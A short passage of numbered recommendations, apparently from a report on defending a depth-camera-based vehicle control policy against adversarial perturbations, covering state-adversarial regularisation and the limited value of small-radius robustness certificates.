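5. Consider state-adversarial regularisation if an attacker could plausibly alter the depth image but not the commands. It has better results than plain adversarial training, but it could halve normal performance, and its benefit on depth images is unknown. A developer who is retraining the policy anyway can try it at a small budget and compare the two versions under the same attacks.

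6. Leave certificates until they cover larger changes. A guarantee against errors of 2 mm per pixel is of little use on a vehicle whose depth camera is already wrong by centimetres.
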